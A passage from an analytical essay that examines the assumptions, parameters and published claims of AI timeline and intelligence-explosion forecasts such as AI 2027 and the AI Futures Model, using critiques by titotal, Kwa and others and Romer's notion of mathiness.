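Those results are hard to reconcile with the forecast published ten days earlier. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched a multiplier of 1.7, AI in the median remaining run already had the taste of a median researcher at a leading lab in September 2026. A researcher with that taste would presumably design some useful tests. The comparison is loose, because designing tests for METR is a different job from choosing experiments for Anthropic, and Anthropic had stronger AI systems than the public ones METR tested. Still, the test results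 came from examining what AI produced, while the forecast's value for AI's taste is inferred from the rest of the model and will remain so until somebody measures taste on the model's own scale.

### Milestones defined by a choice

An Automated Coder is defined by whether a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers or give up AI for software work. No lab is likely to face that choice, so the evidence would have to come from asking managers what they would do. Their answers could depend on employment law or the price of AI as well as on what AI can do.

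An AI can also meet the definition without fully automating coding, although the AI Futures Project described the milestone in December 2025 as an AI that replaces a project's entire coding staff. Suppose a lab produces 20 units of software a month with engineers and AI together, 2 with AI alone, and 1 with engineers alone. The lab would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so by the definition it has an Automated Coder. But losing the engineers would cut its output by 90 per cent, so the AI would not have replaced them.

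The same example shows a problem with using coding uplift as a stand-in for the milestone. Uplift measures how much faster engineers work with AI than without it, but the milestone depends on what AI can do without engineers. Engineers in this lab work 20 times as fast with AI, the uplift Kokotajlo associates with an Automated Coder. If AI alone produced half a unit instead of 2, the uplift would still be 20, but the lab would now keep the engineers.

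The term "Superhuman AI Researcher" is similarly ambiguous. The December description refers to an AI that makes all human researchers obsolete. In November, the modellers described it as roughly the point where a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. An AI could meet the November description without making humans obsolete, if a mixed team still did better than either group alone.

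Labs could measure both milestones before anyone lost a job. They could give one set of projects to AI alone and a similar set to people alone, then compare the results. For now, outsiders rely on judgement. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said it was unsure. It based its view of the model's abilities mostly on one task, which was to train a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview.

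### Naming things before measuring them

Forecasters can fairly reply that scientists in new fields often name a quantity long before they can measure it well. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings because the two liquids do not expand in proportion to each other. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did not propose a temperature scale independent of any particular substance until 1848, when people had already been using thermometers usefully for about two centuries. Fithian's complaint that equal steps in time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty is much like the old complaint that equal steps on a mercury thermometer are not equal steps in temperature.

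The reply works best for the AI research progress multiplier. The AI 2027 forecasts relied on it in April 2025, when nobody had measured it at a leading lab, and 19 months later METR published an estimate with an interval. METR's first trial of coding uplift came in the same period, and time horizon has already needed a second set of tasks because AI became too capable for the first. These variables now meet the standard Romer set with human capital, where the theory led people to measure something.

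Measurement of research taste and the share of tasks automated is further behind. Each has a plausible method of measurement that nobody has fully carried out, which is enough to excuse a new concept for a while. Measuring research taste is more urgent, because the AI Futures Model has used it for a year to forecast how fast AI improves after the Automated Coder, and the modellers now expect that period to begin within months.

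## What the data settle and what the modeller supplies

Forecasters could measure every variable in their models well and still not know whether software progress will run away. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so the growth rate of the software level, S, is proportional to S^(L−B). Let S start at 1 and grow at an initial rate of 1 a year. If L − B is 0.1, every improvement slightly speeds up the next, and after t years

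S = (1 − 0.1t)^(−10)

If L − B is −0.1, every improvement slightly slows the next, and

S = (1 + 0.1t)^10

| Years | S if L − B = 0.1 | S if L − B = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.87 | 2.59 |
| 3 | 35 | 14 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 10 | Infinite | 1,024 |

After one year the two paths differ by only 11 per cent. Estimates of how fast S grows range from less than twofold to more than fivefold a year, so nobody could tell which path they were on. By the third year the gap is 2.6-fold, which a careful observer might notice, but by then the faster path is only two years from the thousandfold gain.

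While humans did the research, labs kept hiring and S grew fairly steadily, so forecasters can use the historical data to estimate r, the ratio L/B, but not L and B separately. Suppose r is 1.25. If L is 0.5 and B is 0.4, L − B is 0.1 and S becomes infinite after ten years. If L is 1 and B is 0.8, L − B is 0.2 and it takes five years. Romer's labour market example has the same problem, because the data gave one equation for two slopes and the economist had to supply the rest.

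### The published estimates of r

Even r is hard to estimate. Modellers usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli (2026) collected the main estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, including two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and one from a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil and colleagues on chess programs.

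| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |

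Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above 1, the threshold for accelerating growth. Eth and Davidson's range starts at 1, and the other four include values above and below 1.

Tadepalli's estimate of r depends heavily on the choice of source. The estimate, 1.07, is 0.92 divided by 0.86, both continuous annual growth rates. The 0.92 pools four measurements of efficiency, and Tadepalli had to decide how much weight to give each. The computation needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test gives 1.17, the computation needed to train language models gives 0.99, and computer vision gives 0.92. The fourth measurement counts only training improvements that work equally well at any scale, and gives 0.09. Used alone, these sources would put r at 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10 respectively.

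The 0.86 is the growth of staff at leading labs, but chips are also a research input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count both and assume that research input triples every year. Using that growth rate in the denominator lowers Tadepalli's r to 0.84. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that efficiency triples every year, so their r is 1. They cite an estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that software improves tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2.1. They found no data on what share of research budgets labs spend on running AI researchers.

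Tadepalli adds a second condition. As well as becoming cheaper to run, AI has to take over the tasks that only humans can do, or those tasks will limit progress. The central estimate for this second return is 3.45, well above 1. It is based on METR's time horizons and assumes that the lengths of real research tasks are distributed like those of METR's test tasks. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations.

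The 49 per cent figure depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so, as Tadepalli points out, it is not the probability of an explosion. It is more informative to break the results down by efficiency growth, since none of the simulations in the slowest fifth explode and 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth do. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together.

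Cunningham and colleagues turned the same condition into a test a lab could run. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. With r equal to 1, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's systems gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported working four times as fast. That is about 9 per cent a point, below the 15 per cent threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

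They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening. But the 15 per cent threshold depends on r. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would be about 8 per cent, and the survey figure would exceed it. The conclusion may well be right, but it requires a low value of r or a good reason to discount the survey.

### Software and chips grew together

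All these estimates of r share a deeper problem, which is that the software level is a residual. The usual formula for effective compute, E = C × S, credits software with any growth in E that more training computation, C, does not explain. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an alternative formula as an extreme case:

E = min(S, C) × C

Under the alternative formula, better algorithms help only when a lab has enough chips to exploit them. If S and C both start at 1 and triple every year, E grows ninefold a year under both formulas, so they would fit the historical record equally well. But if the supply of chips then stops growing and automated researchers make the algorithms a thousand times better, E rises a thousandfold under the usual formula and doesn't change under the alternative.

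Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which counts against the usual formula but does not establish the extreme one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that labs were buying more chips every year and so had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without them. A lab with a fixed supply of chips would look for different improvements, and past data may be a poor guide to what it would find.

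The estimates cover a period when software and chips both improved rapidly, but in an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, only software would improve. This gap in the evidence is as serious as any that Romer found in macroeconomics.

### Can researchers replace chips?

Labs also need chips to run experiments. Millions of AI researchers could keep accelerating progress if a lab can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Otherwise, they will mostly wait for results.

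Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of chips to staff when staff become 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that when σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is the familiar one, r above 1. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if B is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

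They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. In the first version of their model, research uses staff and raw computing power, and σ is 2.58, which means researchers can easily replace chips. In the second version, research uses staff and experiments close in size to the largest current models, and σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

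The same history supports both answers because computing became far cheaper relative to wages while the largest models became far bigger. Labs bought much more computing per employee as its price fell, which looks like easy substitution of computing for labor. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and labs spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if labor could not replace it.

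There is some reason to prefer the version with experiments. If the first version were right, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, the version with experiments rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing each lab spent on research, so they assumed that it was always one third of what the lab spent on training. The estimate of σ doesn't depend on the exact fraction, but it does depend on the fraction staying constant. A constant fraction also implies that every lab could run the same number of near-frontier experiments in 2024 as in 2014. In Romer's terms, this is a fact with unknown truth value. The figure of one third is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much computing on experiments as on final training runs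 in 2024.

Small changes in this parameter have large effects. In the formula that the AI Futures Model uses for experiments, σ equals 1/(1 − ρ). If chips and labour have equal weight, unlimited labour speeds up research by at most 2^(−1/ρ), which is about a thousandfold when ρ is −0.1, 32-fold at −0.2 and fourfold at −0.5. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar limit of about 30 for −0.2 and quotes Epoch's remark that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter".

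A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay argued that the ratio of labour to computing in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude, and that if either were a hard bottleneck, it should have stalled progress by now. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula, but less so against one in which the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. The argument's force therefore depends on which formula is used, the same choice that separated Whitfill and Wu's two results.

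### Thirty-three parameters or eight

The forecasts of when AI will automate research have a similar weakness. METR's Thomas Kwa found that one parameter of the AI Futures Model, as it stood in February 2026, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last.

The arrival date depends heavily on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get faster. As a simplified example, suppose an Automated Coder is ten doublings away and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, it arrives in 40 months. If each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, it arrives in 26. But the first three doublings take 12 months in the first case and just under 11 in the second, a difference that errors in the measured horizons could easily hide. After the Automated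 Coder arrives, the most influential inputs include the rate at which AI's research taste improves with effective compute, which nobody has measured.

Kwa's own model has eight parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. Its forecast for 99 per cent automation of AI research was late 2032, though the same note gives the median as mid-2032. Two inputs affect that date much more than the rest. One is B, how quickly further software improvements get harder, for which Kwa used a range of 0.3 to 1. The other is how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from automating 50 per cent of research tasks to 73 per cent. Kwa's range is about 4.5-fold to 67-fold, which would take 7 to 20 months at the growth rates he assumes for the start of 2026.

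The date is fairly stable within those ranges. Setting B to 0.9 delays it only to 2034, and Kwa found that it would fall after 2036 only if both inputs were unfavourable. This is evidence that a forecast in the early 2030s did not depend on the AI Futures Model's more exotic features, such as superhuman research taste.

Agreement between Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent models would be. Kwa took some of his educated guesses from other timeline models, so the two models share some of their inputs. And when a modeller removes a parameter, the assumption behind it usually stays. Kwa's model leaves out research taste and assumes that one task can't substitute for another, so it has no parameter for either. In his model, AI also never automates research completely. Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative, and together they prevent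 growth from speeding up indefinitely unless the supply of chips or staff does. The model therefore can't show whether the AI Futures Model's fastest scenarios are plausible.

Kwa wanted to test his model on the years before 2026, but there was too little automation then to test it against. Macroeconomists can at least test a model of recessions against some past recessions.

### Why runaway growth is harder to get

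The infinite value in the table at the start of this section depends on treating research as continuous, but labs improve AI in rounds. When research proceeds in rounds, capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the length of a round, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time, shrinks toward zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

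Suppose the first round takes 12 months. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the first four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and infinitely many rounds finish within two years. If the nth round instead takes 12/n months, the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, the total grows without limit, and only finitely many rounds finish by any given date. Yet the first three rounds take 21 months in the first case and 22 in the second.

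The size of each improvement hardly affects whether capability reaches infinity in finite time. If the rounds of improvement get shorter fast enough, adding 1 to capability each round is sufficient, but if they don't, even squaring capability each round produces only very fast growth. This distinction doesn't appear in earlier models because, in their equation, any growth that keeps speeding up faster than an exponential also reaches infinity in finite time.

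Since rounds can't become arbitrarily short in practice, the study predicts that growth will accelerate while AI shortens them, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off. This forecast is less extreme than a singularity but hardly reassuring. Even if AI only made research ten times faster and growth never accelerated again, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

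The result also limits what labs can learn from their own data. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on how the speed of improvement changes with capability over the whole future, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm or exclude one without an assumption about how that relationship continues. Growth rates that keep rising by 10 points a month, from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and so on, never produce a singularity, even though they look explosive. A measured return above 1 is still some evidence of an explosion. The study recommends tracking generation times as well, and suggests that governments could require labs to report them.

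The value of r also doesn't show how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. To estimate that for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain AI might become. He later agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is "way bigger" than the range in his simulation, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

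### A modest forecast under the same test

A formal model with a modest conclusion can depend just as heavily on what its author supplied. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which, if AI cuts costs on a small share of tasks, the gain for the whole economy is roughly that share multiplied by the average saving. For example, a 10 per cent saving on 5 per cent of tasks raises productivity by about 0.5 per cent.

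Acemoglu gave his inputs in an article for Fortune (2024). He expected AI to meaningfully affect 4.6 per cent of tasks in the American economy within a decade, and took an average gain of 14 per cent from existing studies of businesses using generative AI. Multiplying the two gives about 0.64 per cent, which matches his result apart from rounding.

The 14 per cent comes from data on what AI tools had done for the people who used them, while the 4.6 per cent is a judgement about the next ten years. Acemoglu discounted the latter heavily for cost by assuming that only about one in four of the tasks AI could do would be worth giving to it. Without the discount, his estimate would be about 2.6 per cent over the decade.

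*AI Economics* (2026), a comparison on a personal website, compares this with Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year, about 27 times Acemoglu's. Anthropic applied no discount for cost, reasoning that people who already use its AI must find it worthwhile. That is sensible for tasks people have chosen to give to AI, but it is little evidence about the ones they haven't. Allowing for failed tasks and new bottlenecks reduced Anthropic's figure to between 0.7 and 1.2 points, still more than ten times Acemoglu's. The cost discount can account for a factor of four, so most of the difference must come from other inputs.

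Other economists fall between the two. A table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists estimates from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year up to 0.6. Acemoglu has hardly changed his estimate, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports as roughly 0.55 per cent for the next decade.

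Acemoglu openly states his theorem's main condition in the abstract, that AI's effects come from savings on individual tasks. That condition excludes the feedback in the takeoff models, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. His low figure is therefore not evidence that the feedback is weak, and anyone who cites it as such evidence is treating an assumption as a finding. His estimate of the affected tasks also depended on what AI could do. In 2024 he thought that helping doctors with diagnosis would need much more reliable systems, and a forecaster today would have to check whether that is still true.

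### What stating the assumptions achieves

AI forecasters have a good reply to the charge that they build their conclusions into their assumptions. Someone deciding now how to regulate AI can't wait for better data, and an explicit model at least lets readers see the modeller's guesses and replace them.

This answers a large part of Romer's complaint. In his labour-market example, the decisive assumption was a zero in a statement about an error term, where hardly anyone would look. Kwa, who is outside the AI Futures Project, could find the parameter that moved the project's forecast date by 21 years and publicly disagree with it. Tadepalli went further and ranked all six inputs by their influence on the result. If Smets and Wouters had published a similar ranking in 2007, readers could have seen how much their account of inflation depended on their priors.

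But readers can change only what the modeller has made adjustable. They can enter a different growth rate for software, but they usually can't replace E = C × S with a formula in which algorithms need more chips to be useful. They may also have no better grounds for their numbers than the modeller had. If they move a forecast from 2030 to 2040 by changing an unmeasured parameter, they learn how the model behaves but nothing new about AI.

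Agreement between models can also be misleading, because a guess that several modellers have borrowed can start to look like an established result. Tadepalli took the central value for how well one research task can substitute for another from Epoch's GATE model, and Kwa likewise took values from earlier timeline models.

Forecasters could deal with some of this by reporting results under rival assumptions, as Whitfill and Wu did with their two values of σ. A median date combines such disagreements into one number, so a reader can't tell whether most simulations fall near it or half fall well before it and half well after.

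Romer's remedy was to look for episodes in which only one thing changed, and AI labs could create such episodes deliberately. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and measuring how much each team achieves. That would be expensive, so they also propose using AI systems in place of some of the human researchers. The cheapest option is to ask managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

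## Do the published claims match the models?

A forecaster can publish every assumption in a model and still describe the model wrongly. The best-documented example is the timelines forecast that accompanied AI 2027 in April 2025. Two months later, the computational physicist titotal compared the forecast's text with its roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The AI Futures Project replied in December with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Each disputed claim should be judged by whether it would have misled a careful reader who saw only the text.

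### A curve that reaches infinity on schedule

Most of the critique concerns time horizon extension, the simpler of the forecast's two methods. This method started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate. Two forecasters chose the parameters. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, and his colleague thought a month and a half would be enough.

Lifland gave 45 per cent weight to a curve he called superexponential, on which "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many doublings then take

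4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling, around the start of 2029. After t months it is

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

When titotal used this curve to find the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number.

The 45 months do not depend on the starting horizon. If AI in April 2025 could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, 60 billion times shorter than the actual starting horizon, it would need about 36 extra doublings to reach ten years of work but would get there only eight months later, after 45 months instead of 37. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the delay would be more than 13 years. A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

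The AI Futures Project replied that a modeller who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because if doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI has much harder doublings ahead of it. That is a good answer. With the whole curve shifted this way, the 15-nanosecond AI would need about 16 years for its first doubling and 160 years for its horizon to reach infinity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, likewise thought the model only had to work from 2025 onwards, and that it was acceptable for it to output nonsense after a singularity.

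The date of infinity still depends on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent. The forecasters gave a range for the doubling time but a single, unexplained value for the 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, infinity arrives after 90 months, and at 15 per cent after 30. Anyone who read the description knew the rate, but few would have realised that it implied a date for infinity. One reader who had opened the code recalls in *The practical value of flawed models* turning off the superexponential curve because it looked suspicious, without noticing how strange it was. The description was accurate, but its fault was leaving this consequence unstated, much as Lucas and Moll left readers to work out what their limits implied.

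### The arguments for the curve

One of the original arguments for superexponential growth, which the forecasters have since dropped, was backwards. They observed that labs had begun releasing AI sooner after training it, and thought this made the trend steeper than release dates suggested. Suppose two systems came out 12 months apart, with a seven-month delay after training for the first and a one-month delay for the second. The lab finished training them 18 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest.

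They kept and developed two others. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The second is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between them. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than doubling it from one minute to two, which depends more on specialised knowledge.

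The original write-up had said it was unclear whether horizons would ever become infinite. On the second argument, titotal doubted that long tasks get easier for AI, because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks. In a later exchange, titotal calculated that the horizon would go from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a jump when training a new model takes longer. This is a serious objection, and the group's August 2026 revision, which simulates training runs, partly answers it.

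Even if the argument from infinite horizons is sound, it doesn't support a rate of 10 per cent. Growth could stay close to exponential for years before it bends upwards, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. Lifland later estimated how hard various doublings would be, then checked what his estimates implied for the curve. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling is about 7 per cent easier than the last, and comparing weeks with years implied 30 per cent. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept its shape because he had found no better curve that was as simple, and used a central value of 8 per cent in the next model.

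### Where the text and the code differed

The forecasters called their main alternative curve exponential, but it also grew faster than an exponential once the simulation included AI's help with research. They replied that it was exponential in effective compute, and added a qualification to the text. This was clear from the full method, but someone who looked only at the names of the curves might have missed it.

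A larger problem was how the code calculated AI's help. Research speed rose from 1.1 times normal at the start to, in Lifland's case, 8.5 times normal with a superhuman coder. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it gave a speed of about 0.6 times normal in 2022, which would mean that AI progress had since become 66 per cent faster. Lifland's colleague had estimated AI's contribution at between 3 and 30 per cent.

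The AI Futures Project accepted that this was a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the multiplier minus 1, so that it could never fall below 1. Halfway to the milestone, the two calculations give:

- As coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06
- As intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Correcting the bug moved the median date nine months later. The bug was an ordinary error, not mathiness, but nobody could have found it by reading the write-up, because the write-up contained almost no equations.

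The forecasters preferred their second method, called benchmarks and gaps. For the benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores on METR's RE-Bench. The curve gave an 80 per cent interval of early 2026 to early 2027 for when AI would match the best human score. The simulation never used this result; Lifland instead entered a range of September 2025 to January 2031, and his colleague entered August 2025 to November 2026.

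At first titotal accused the forecasters of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised. The forecasters pointed out that they had explained, directly beneath the curve, why they adjusted it, and that two people who had simply used the fitted curve would have entered the same dates. A careful reader could therefore have worked out that the test data had only informed two people's judgement, but the section gave most readers the impression that the data determined the result. The forecasters clarified the text and left RE-Bench out of their next model.

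The most misleading item was a graph of rising time horizons on the AI 2027 website. According to its caption, each doubling was 15 per cent easier than the last. The forecast used 10 per cent, and neither of the forecast's methods had produced the curve. Lifland had meant to replace the curve with a real run of the model but ran out of time. Because of another coding error, the curve did not follow the 15 per cent rule either.

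Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the AI 2027 story, called the curve AI 2027's prediction and was pleased when new AI systems landed on it. Kokotajlo also said the new results seemed consistent with the forecast, but added that it was far too early to tell. The group apologised for the graph but argued that it had made their case look weaker. The drawn curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central path, so the new results would have looked even better against the real forecast. This is evidence that the group acted in good faith, but any reader who thought the new results were testing the model was still mistaken, because the results were being compared with a sketch.

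### Six curves and the surviving conclusion

METR's original data had only 11 points, and titotal drew six curves through all or some of them, each with a story to justify it. None of the six was meant as a serious forecast.

| Curve | Reaches a month and a half | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20 per cent faster than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI helping research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
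| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradually accelerating, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Exponential at first, then levelling off | Never | Never |

The AI Futures Project liked this exercise and said it would have fit on the project's own blog. METR's November 2026 estimate for a leading AI system, about a working week, has since ruled out the first two curves. The second was the forecast's own curve, drawn with the central values of Lifland's colleague. Its failure is evidence against those values, but it doesn't refute the whole forecast, which gave substantial weight to slower growth.

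The group rejected the larger criticism, that nobody should make decisions using a model with so little evidence behind it. Lifland argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will arrive, even if only implicitly by ignoring the question. He thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. He also defended the model's complexity, because with a simpler model he would have had to adjust intuitively for whatever it left out.

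The group held that its main conclusion had also survived. Together, the corrections from titotal, another critic and the forecasters themselves moved Lifland's median for the time horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to about 30. AI 2027 presented 2027 as a plausible year, and it is still plausible at 30 per cent. But readers who took the first median at face value got a date more than two years earlier than the corrected model gives.

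Mowshowitz sided with the forecasters overall. He agreed with titotal that the parameters needed more uncertainty, that the calculation of AI's help was wrong and that the graph was poor. But he thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics, and that a modeller has to justify a choice only if it affects the result. For instance, the forecasters had guessed the highest score that AI could reach on RE-Bench, and any guess comfortably above the best human score gave much the same date. He was more worried than titotal that the two forecasters' thresholds were far apart in the first method, where one chose ten years and the other a month and a half, yet in the second they agreed on half a month for a slightly easier milestone. He wanted to know how they reconciled those views.

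Mowshowitz concluded that the criticisms changed "only the price" and not the fundamental findings. This is fair for the general idea that AI could soon speed up its own development, but it understates the critique. People needed the simulation for the dates, not for the general idea, and Mowshowitz himself says that 2028 is very different from 2029.

### Forethought's caveats

Davidson and Houlden's paper on the size of a software explosion prompted a similar argument about presentation. A critic told Davidson that the paper was far more detailed than its evidence could justify. For example, the paper estimated that fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning could yield a gain of 3 to 30 times, and the critic asked why it could not be 300 times or 3 million. The critic feared that readers would mistake the paper's formality for evidence, because it had 40 pages, a Monte Carlo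 simulation and a model from growth economics.

Davidson answered that the model was four lines of code and the paper was long because he had tried to estimate each input in several ways. The simulation let other people enter their own numbers. He also pointed to the summary of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which calls the model "extremely basic" and a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and says that its authors don't put much faith in the specific numbers. An earlier draft contained more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive.

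Davidson had advertised the paper as showing "exactly" how big the explosion might be, but he removed the word in response to the critic. He said he had only meant to contrast the paper with his earlier one, which asked whether an explosion would happen at all. He also added the warning at the top about guesswork and subjective judgement, and marked the estimate of software's ultimate limits as a massive remaining uncertainty.

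A careful reader of the original summary would not have been misled about how rough the model was, but vivid numbers are easier to remember than warnings. Just before its caveats, the summary describes software becoming a million times more efficient, which could turn 30,000 AIs as good as top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. The critic was right that readers can't tell from a general warning which number to distrust most. The later note about software's limits makes this clear and should appear beside that estimate.

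### When forecasters overrule their models

AI 2027 is set in a year that was not its authors' median forecast. A footnote on the front page, quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, described the story as "something like our mode", meaning the single most likely year. Careful readers would have seen the footnote, but the title reached many more people. In the same discussion, a team member recalled that it had been too late to rewrite everything to happen a year later.

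Lifland also disagreed with his own models. With his parameters, the two methods gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but his stated median was 2030. He thought that whatever the models left out was more likely to cause delay than to speed things up.

Lifland had published the disagreement in the original write-up, before anyone attacked it, so his case differs from the escape route that Pfleiderer saw in chameleon models, though the two could look alike. The corrected time horizon model gave November 2029, very close to the date he had already chosen, so his judgement also held up better than the original calculation.

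The modelling influenced the forecasts without determining them, although a reader might reasonably skip the simulation if Lifland could get nearer to the corrected answer by intuition. Kokotajlo moved his own median from 2027 to 2028 largely because of the modelling, and Lifland's estimate has moved in both directions as the models changed. Readers can judge how much the models matter only if forecasters keep publishing both the model's date and their own, and explaining the gap between them.

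### Drawing the curve by hand

In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight doubted that the mathematics added much. Simulation is most useful when the rules are well understood but their consequences are complicated, as with the climate. The time horizon method mostly predicts how fast one line on a graph will go up, and nobody knows the rules that govern it. So dynomight plotted METR's data, drew 50 plausible futures by hand, and counted how many had reached each horizon by each date.

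| Horizon at 80 per cent success | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Reached by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2028.7 | 2032.3 | 2039.3 | 94% |
| One year | 2029.5 | 2034.8 | 2041.4 | 88% |
| Ten years | 2029.2 | 2037.7 | 2045.0 | 54% |

This method is attractive because a reader can see what the forecaster believes by looking at all 50 curves, and no hidden parameter sets the deadline. It also separates the argument about the data from the argument about the model, because a bug in someone's code is no reason to expect the points on the graph to stop rising.

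Even in this table, though, the words don't match the numbers. It gives 2045 as the date by which 90 per cent of the curves reach a ten-year horizon, but only 54 per cent reach it by 2050, so the percentiles must leave out the curves that never get there. Counting all 50 curves, the median date is later than 2045, not 2037.7. A careful reader can find this from the table alone, unlike the bug in Lifland's code, but a hurried one would take away a date at least seven years too early.

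The hand-drawn curves also look slow so far. If time horizons kept growing at METR's latest estimated pace, and those at 80 per cent success stayed about a quarter as long as those at 50 per cent, AI would reach the one-month line in early 2028, earlier than on about nine in ten of the curves. Drawing by hand is probably as good as a formula for extending a single trend, but neither can show how a chip shortage would affect it. The later AI Futures Model can, so dynomight's criticism applies less to that model.

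### The word itself

At least one critic has accused AI 2027 of mathiness. In the newsletter article *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast #54*, Canducci defines the term as "the use of mathematical formalism to lend credibility to fundamentally speculative claims". The article attributes the term to cognitive scientists instead of Romer, and its definition is closer to the popular account than to Romer's.

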